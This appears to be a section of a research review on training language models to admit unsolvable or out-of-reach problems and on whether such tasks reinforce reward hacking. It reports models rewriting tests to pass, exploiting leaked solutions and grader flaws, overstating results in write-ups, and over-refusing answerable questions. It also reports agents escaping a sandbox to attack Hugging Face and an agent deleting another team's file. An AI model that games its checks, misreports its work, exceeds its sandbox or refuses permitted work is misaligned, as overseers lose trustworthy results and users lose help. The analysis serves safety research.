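| Response | Reward if the problem has an answer | Reward if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

Here β is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct, λ sets the size of the reward, and τ is a target accuracy that rises during training from 0.4 towards 1. If λ is 1, admitting inability earns more reward than an attempt when β is below τ/2. This threshold would rise from 20% to 50% over the full schedule, and its low starting value encourages attempts when the model has most to learn.

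The penalty of 0.5 discourages the model from calling a problem unsolvable just because it is hard. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability u, and would solve it with probability s if it had an answer. Calling it unsolvable then earns more than an attempt if

u > (s + 0.5) / (s + 1.5)

For s = 0.1, the threshold is 37.5%. Without the penalty it would be 9%, so a weak model would call problems unsolvable on little evidence.

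Even with the penalty, guessing "unsolvable" can increase a model's reward. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, the guess is better than an attempt whenever the chance that the problem is unsolvable exceeds one third. In the training set, 45% of problems are unsolvable, so a model that couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones would get more reward by calling all problems of this kind unsolvable than by attempting them. That would be a new form of bluffing, in which the model confidently claims that a problem is unsolvable instead of confidently answering it.

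### What UnsolvableRL achieved

The table shows how Qwen3-4B changed, in per cent. "Detected" is the share of unsolvable problems that the model called unsolvable.

| Problems | Solved | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 81.0 → 94.5 | 17.0 → 99.0 |
| Network, closed loop | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 |
| Network, open path | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 |
| Hitori | 34.5 → 63.5 | 6.5 → 94.5 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 |
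| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 |
| AIME 2024–25 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 |
| Average | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 |

The averages are impressive, but six of the seven rows cover the same kinds of puzzles the model trained on. On AIME, the model still missed about 60% of the contradictory problems, and its accuracy on the solvable ones hardly changed. Models that solve such problems well also don't necessarily detect contradictions well. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model when the study appeared, solved 95% of the solvable AIME problems but detected only 21% of the unsolvable ones.

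Peng and colleagues don't report how often the models called a solvable problem unsolvable. But the share of solvable problems a model solved sets an upper limit on these false alarms, since it can't have rejected a problem it solved. On easy mazes, the four-billion-parameter model's false-alarm rate was at most 3.5%, so it could clearly tell solvable mazes from unsolvable ones. The evidence is much weaker on AIME, where its false-alarm rate was at most 30.4%, compared with a detection rate of 40.4%.

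On easy mazes, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B detected 95% of the unsolvable ones after training but solved none of the solvable ones. A model that called nearly every maze unsolvable would get the same result, so the high detection rate may not show that Qwen3-1.7B can tell unsolvable mazes from solvable ones.

Training only slightly increased Qwen3-4B's use of the phrase for admitting inability, from 5.9% of problems to 6.9%. On AIME, the trained model never used the phrase, although it got 30% of the solvable problems wrong. It hadn't used the phrase there before training either, so there were no uses to reward.

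### Why the training set needs unsolvable problems

Peng and colleagues also trained versions without the penalty, the unsolvable problems, or both. The table shows the results after 120 updates as percentages.

| Training problems | Penalty | Qwen3-4B solved | Qwen3-4B detected | Qwen3-1.7B solved | Qwen3-1.7B detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable only | None | 57.7 | 62.6 | 22.2 | 68.8 |
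| Solvable only | −0.5 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Both kinds | None | 60.6 | 84.8 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
| Both kinds | −0.5 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 24.2 | 74.2 |

When training uses only solvable problems and a penalty for answering "unsolvable", that answer is always wrong and is penalized more than other wrong answers. The smaller model almost stopped giving it, but the larger one still detected 44% of unsolvable problems, slightly more than before training.

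Training only on solvable problems may not always teach a model to assume that every problem has an answer. The first row shows that detection of unsolvable problems rose by more than 20 points in both Qwen models under this training, whereas it collapsed in the Llama model described earlier. The effect therefore depends on the starting model, though these are single training runs.

### Saying what is missing

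A model can guess "unsolvable" correctly without knowing why. One remedy is to pay for the reason as well, as Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, do. One of their examples defines x through an equation and then asks for x² + y. An "I don't know" earns 0.3 on such a question, and a correct explanation, that the question never defines y, earns another 0.7. A small model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Every response can also earn a point for correct formatting.)

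They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 examples, then trained it with GRPO on the synthetic maths problems from the hallucination tax study, about 30% of which are unanswerable. The table gives results in per cent on a test that mixes maths with other subjects.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained correctly |
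|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Imitation only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained without credit for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

The three-billion-parameter model ended up better than DeepSeek-R1 at explaining why a question had no answer. Most of that skill came from the imitation stage, and giving credit for explanations added about five points.

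Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The third row is a fairer comparison, since it shows similar training without unanswerable questions. That training reached 67.5% and almost never produced a mistaken "I don't know", whereas the full method declined a fifth of the answerable questions.

The model declined more answerable questions when the penalty for doing so was lighter, and with no penalty it declined 36% of them. On the project's web page, Zhai, Liang and colleagues report that the refusal rate reached nearly 100% in early training runs, before they added the penalty.

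Abstain-R1's penalty for responding "I don't know" to answerable questions also encourages wrong answers to problems that are merely too hard for the model. In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong answer gets +0.38. The same group would have no effect under a binary reward. UnsolvableRL avoids this problem by giving the model a separate way to admit inability, though the model rarely used it.

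### Detecting the flaw and answering anyway

A model may fail to decline an impossible problem even when it can find the flaw. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gave 1,000 unanswerable maths problems to five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt told them to say "I don't know" if information was missing, but they did so on only 17.9% to 52.5% of the problems.

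All five models failed more often by reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit than by inventing an answer. In some cases, they had already written that the question lacked information. In training, such a rollout would look just like an unfinished attempt at a long, solvable problem.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. Of the attempts that had run out of tokens, 53% to 85% produced an "I don't know" at some interruption. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models gave a correct reason at least 81% of the time. But asking this reveals that the question has a flaw, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have suspected one without being told.

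A probe of the models' internal activations is better evidence, because it gives the model no hint. For most models, the probe classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a model internally represents a problem as unsolvable and whether its output states this.

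The first study also used its probe to improve the models without retraining them. When the probe signals a probable flaw, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing and tells the model not to guess. This raised Qwen3-8B's correct abstention from 47% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed at about 61%. But accuracy doesn't capture every false alarm, because it would stay the same if the warning led the model to decline a solvable problem that it would have failed anyway. Those are the hard problems that are easiest to confuse with impossible ones.

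### Agents without the right tools

A task can be impossible for an agent, a model that acts through software tools, because a tool it needs is missing. A trainer can check whether the tool is there, and so can grade the agent's claim that the task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models complete tasks from four existing benchmarks, found the tools that all of the successful runs used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible. People checked 283 of them and found that 95% were. The rest could still be done with another tool.

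Researchers asked nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of wrongly going ahead with infeasible tasks, at 23.5%, compared with 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Going ahead used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. GPT-5.5 may also have been more cautious in general, since it completed 51% of the original, feasible tasks while DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 60%.

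Dividing the work between two models helped a lot. Eight pairs, in which one model planned and the other carried out the plan, went ahead with only 2.6% to 19.6% of the infeasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing tool because the planner has to list what the task requires before the other model acts.

They also report that models correctly completed many of the supposedly infeasible tasks. In 91 of the 100 successes they checked, the model answered without using any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised the benchmark. If so, a task can be impossible for one model and easy for another even with the same tools. The number of successes is uncertain, though, because the published counts match the number of tasks each model attempted, whether or not it succeeded.

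Agents that go ahead despite a problem can do more damage than a wrong answer would. According to *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), they may invent buttons, fill in the wrong fields or report success too early, even when they could have told the user about it.

### From artificial flaws to problems that are merely too hard

Training a model on questions with artificial flaws would be more useful if it also taught the model to recognise problems beyond its ability. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a solvable problem that is too hard has no visible flaw in the question, such as an undefined symbol or a missing price.

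The most direct evidence, from UnsolvableRL, is discouraging. Training more than doubled Qwen3-4B's detection of unsolvable problems but raised its use of "beyond my capabilities" by only one point, even though the reward covered both.

The skill may not carry over fully to new kinds of unsolvable problem. Peng and colleagues tested the trained model on two unfamiliar puzzles. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, it detected 16% of the unsolvable cases, up from none. On Zebra Logic, a set of deduction puzzles, it detected 87% but solved only 9% of the solvable ones, so it may have called most of the solvable puzzles unsolvable too. Abstain-R1 did somewhat better on unfamiliar tests. On one, it declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and 17% of answerable ones, up from 15%.

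Models carry some information about their own limits. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) finds that both the wording of a model's reasoning and its internal activations help predict which problems it will fail. The paper calls these problems "unsolvable", but it measures only whether the model can solve them. The activations were less informative for programming than for maths, perhaps because programming tasks look less obviously hard before the model starts on them.

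The usual tests can't show whether a model distinguishes hard problems from impossible ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. An honest "I don't know" to a solvable problem far beyond the model's ability therefore counts as a mistake. The paper's own model declines hard and impossible problems with the same words, which may suit a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers but doesn't tell a trainer which problems to try again.

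### Labels that expire

A proof that a problem has no solution stays valid for every later model, while "out of reach" describes only one model at one time. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). No person or machine had solved these problems before, so a trainer could reasonably have labelled all of them out of reach. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs.

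The results also show that hard and impossible problems can stay mixed together for a long time. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372. Anyone who had asked a model to prove one of those false statements would have unknowingly given it an impossible problem. The rest of the 4,000 problems may include more false statements, and the model's failure to solve them doesn't show which ones they are.

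Training labels that mark a problem as "out of reach" therefore need to specify the model and date. TruthRL's fixed list of out-of-knowledge questions could become outdated. UnsolvableRL avoids this by measuring β again in every group, but each group has only 12 rollouts. Even if all 12 fail, the pass rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

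## Do tasks out of reach teach cheating?

Under GRPO, a problem that the model always fails does no direct harm as long as the grader recognises every failure. But many graders have flaws. A coding agent may find the reference solution in a leftover file, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Earning reward through such an exploit, without doing the task, is called *reward hacking*. If a task is out of reach and its grader is flawed, the only rollouts that earn reward may be those that use an exploit, and training then makes exploits more common.

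### When the flaw is easier to find than the solution

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 0.1% of rollouts and exploits a flaw in the grader in 1%. Both earn a reward of 1, and the other 98.9% of rollouts earn 0. On average, 1,000 groups of 16 rollouts would contain about 16 honest solutions and 160 exploits, so 91% of the rewarded rollouts would be exploits. The flaw also raises the share of groups with a rewarded rollout from 1.6% to 16.2%, so a trainer who watches only the reward will think the task is about ten times as productive as it is.

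A lone exploit in a group gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone honest solution would. If both appear in one group, their advantages are equal because the grader gives them the same reward.

The balance depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. The table keeps the exploit rate at 1%.

| Honest pass rate | Exploits among rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
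| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |

Each exploit is also reinforced less on easier tasks. If four honest solutions appear in the same group of 16, the exploit's advantage falls to +1.48. That is still positive, so easier tasks slow the growth of the habit but don't stop it.

Once exploits are common, the advantage for an honest solution also shrinks. In a group of 16 rollouts with eight exploits and one honest solution, the honest solution's advantage is only +0.88. If all 16 rollouts use the exploit, every advantage is zero, and the group does nothing to move the model back toward honest solutions.

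Something similar happens in real training. In an early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, 12.33% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks recovered leaked solutions, but 42.84% of the rewarded attempts did. So at most 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most 16.5% earned one without a leaked solution. The tasks were not necessarily out of reach, yet exploits made up a large part of what training reinforced. The team then removed the leaks and protected the test files.

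An exploit earns no reward unless it gets past the grader. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 attempts at competitive programming problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, usually sample answers copied into the program, but 59 of those failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct algorithm. So the risk of teaching a model to cheat depends at least as much on the grader as on the difficulty of the task.

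Curriculum filtering can make cheating worse. A filter based on measured pass rates normally drops a task the model can't solve, but if the model passes 25% of the time by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the task appears to be at an ideal difficulty. Among tasks that are out of reach, the filter therefore keeps the ones with exploitable graders.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Telling an exploit from a real solution usually takes careful inspection. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from 2025, avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing collections and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. Any program that passes must violate the description,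 so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test. The models could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions with feedback on each failure. These are the cheating rates on the harder collection, which comes from real software projects.

| Model | One-off (%) | Conflicting (%) | Conflicting, with a way to stop (%) |
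|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 54 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54 | 50 | Much smaller reduction |
| o3 | 39 | 49 | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of the one-off tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks that were short, self-contained problems. These models are now old, but the tasks are still in use, for example in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies the effects of rewarding misbehaviour in training.

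In the experiment behind the last column, a model could end its attempt by flagging the task for human review. For the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating disappeared without any retraining. The original instructions had already told them to stop, but the procedure kept returning failed submissions for another try. The prompt's wording also mattered. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one.

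*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models, so it doesn't show whether their tendency to cheat comes from pretraining, later training, or practice on tasks with exploitable graders.

Training should probably include an acceptable way to give up. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains one exploit that the grader misses, one "I can't do this" and 14 ordinary failures. Under a binary reward, the admission gets an advantage of −0.26. If the rewards are 1 for passing, 0 for admitting failure and −1 for failing, the admission gets +1.54, but the exploit gets +3.44. Credit for admitting failure gives the model an alternative to cheating, but undetected cheating is still rewarded more.

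### Whether difficulty makes cheating more likely

The worked example held the exploit rate fixed, but in practice the rate probably rises as honest success becomes harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty. Five models played ten games at every level. For most combinations of model and game, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* found a smaller effect from repeated failure. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 33% to 38%.

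Research at Anthropic points to a possible mechanism. According to the news site The Decoder, the company's researchers generated 1,000 stories for each of a range of emotions and used them to find the pattern of activity inside a Claude model that matched each emotion. Changing the strength of these patterns changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks, and the pattern for desperation pushed it towards shortcuts.

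The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* gives the example of code that is impossible to write, where an internal state associated with desperation may lead Claude to alter the tests instead of admitting that the task can't be done. The same state can also be useful, since it became active when Claude had used up much of its computing budget, and Claude then worked more efficiently. The finding doesn't depend on Claude feeling anything.

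These results describe how models behave on hard tasks, so they indicate the exploit rate at the start of training. They don't show that training on hard tasks makes a model more likely to cheat on other tasks.

### How often current models cheat

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that differences in training explain why some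 models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench*, which tested fewer and older models, had found that stronger models generally cheated more.

The newest models vary greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the average rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

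| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Small differences mean little here, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The definition of cheating is also broad, and includes a scenario where an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

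The low rates at the top show that a very capable model need not cheat often on ordinary work, but not what the same model would do on an impossible task. The developers haven't published enough about their training to explain the differences. We also can't infer a trend from METR's result in June and OpenAI's low rates in December, because the tests are different.

A model that cheats on a test can harm people who have no part in the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Faisal also cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

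### Repairing the grader

The obvious remedy is to fix the flaw, since a task with a sound grader can't reward an exploit. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trainers removed later versions of the code that could reveal the solution, and ran each submission's tests in a separate environment so that the model couldn't tamper with them. An AI judge then examined the submissions that passed, and any it classified as hacks earned zero.

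Other judges looked at groups in which every attempt failed and decided whether the task was truly hard, lacked necessary information, or had a broken environment or grader. This partly separates causes that all produce scores of zero.

On a task that is far out of reach, a judge has to be very accurate to keep exploits from earning most of the reward. In 2025, AI judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s short problems but only 42–65% on its software tasks. If a judge caught 65% of exploits in the worked example, exploits would still earn reward in 0.35% of rollouts and honest solutions in 0.1%, so 78% of the rewarded rollouts would be exploits. The judge would need to catch 90% of exploits to make rewarded exploits and honest solutions equally common. Because only the exploits the judge misses earn reward, training may also gradually favour cheating that is harder to detect.

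### Training where the model succeeds one time in four

A more drastic proposal is to train on tasks the model solves about once in four attempts, instead of tasks at the limit of its ability. The proposal rests on the claim that developers favour tasks a model usually fails but can solve within 64 attempts. A task with a 1% pass rate fits that description, since the model has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model trained mostly on such tasks spends most of its training failing. If a state resembling desperation is active for much of that time, even the successful rollouts may reinforce that state and the shortcuts it encourages.

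Supporters also argue that when a task takes everything a model can do, any habit that doesn't raise the score, including care about what the user actually wanted, reduces its reward. An easier task leaves room for those habits.

The arithmetic partly supports the proposal. If 1% of rollouts are exploits, moving from tasks with a 1% honest pass rate to tasks with a 25% rate cuts the share of rewarded rollouts that are exploits from 50% to 4%. The move needn't weaken the ordinary learning signal, because the variance of the reward at a 25% pass rate is three-quarters of its maximum. But many published methods already aim for intermediate pass rates, so it isn't clear how much the proposal would change current training.

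The main objection to a strict rule against training on problems a model can't yet solve is that the model may end up less capable. Qu and colleagues' model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, and a strict rule would have excluded these at the start. A developer who gives up such gains may fall behind competitors. Hints might reduce this loss by raising the honest pass rate on a hard problem to 25%, which would let the problem stay in training, but nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces cheating.

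How much the proposal would help depends on how much more a hard task teaches than an easier one, and how much more it damages the model's behaviour. Nobody has measured either. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard task teaches ten times as much but does a hundred times the damage. A developer could then train on ten times as many easier tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the damage. If a hard task did only five times the damage, the same switch would leave the model worse behaved.

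No published experiment appears to compare misbehaviour after training on tasks with different pass rates. A trainer could run one by planting the same flaw in two sets of tasks, one that the model solves honestly 1% of the time and one that it solves honestly 25% of the time. The trainer would train a copy of the model on each set until both copies had gained equally in ability, then compare how often they cheat on new tasks. The pass rates would have to count only honest solutions, because the proposal should not select tasks that the model passes by cheating.

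Like strict filtering, easier training could also leave the model unprepared for tasks it can't do.

### Rewarding an honest account of failure

A model can also deceive a grader or a user in how it describes its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results. This doesn't show that training on hard tasks caused the exaggeration, but a grader who relied on the write-ups would have rewarded it.

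OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a separate reward for honesty. After the model answers, it is asked to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. A second model scores this *confession* for accuracy and completeness. The confession never changes the reward for the answer, so an exploit keeps its reward whether or not the model admits to it.

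That separation is essential because if trainers took away the reward whenever a model confessed to an exploit, the model would earn more by hiding it. Trainers can still use confessions to find and repair flawed graders. Like DCPO's separate reward for confidence, a separate reward for confession doesn't reinforce a failed answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, caused for example by ambiguous instructions, rather than deceit.

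In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. The researchers think that a true account, backed by evidence, is easier to write than a false one that satisfies a judge.

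This was a small experiment, and the result may not hold under longer training. If the judge rewards confessions without checking them, a model could learn to admit to vague or trivial faults in every answer. It could also learn which false accounts a judge accepts. Confessions make cheating easier to find but don't directly discourage it, since a model can cheat, confess without penalty and collect both rewards.

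### Rewarding a report that the task is flawed

One untested proposal is to reward a model more for reporting a flaw in the grader than for exploiting it. If passing a task earns a reward of 1, a report that the grader can be fooled might earn 1.1 if judges accept it. The model would have to explain the flaw and demonstrate it with two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which passes. People would then confirm the report and repair the task.

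Under GRPO, the bonus does little at first. In a group of 16 with one exploit, one accepted report and 14 failures, the report gets an advantage of +2.79 and the exploit +2.50, so training strengthens both. The bonus makes training discourage exploits only when failures are rare. In a group split evenly between reports and exploits, for example, normalisation gives each report +1 and each exploit −1.

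False reports are the most obvious way to game the scheme, and the incentive to make them is strongest on hard tasks. If an honest attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, a false report earns more on average whenever judges accept more than about 0.09% of them. A penalty of 0.1 for a rejected report raises that break-even rate to about 8%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to about 48%. But heavy penalties also discourage true reports that the model isn't sure it can prove. A milder version would return the task after a rejected report, remove the option to report, and penalise only models that often make false reports.

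The scheme also gives the model practice at finding flaws. The model might report only the flaws that judges can easily verify and keep using the rest. Trainers could test for this by planting known flaws and counting how often the model exploits them without reporting them, but the test would cover only the kinds of flaw they thought to plant.
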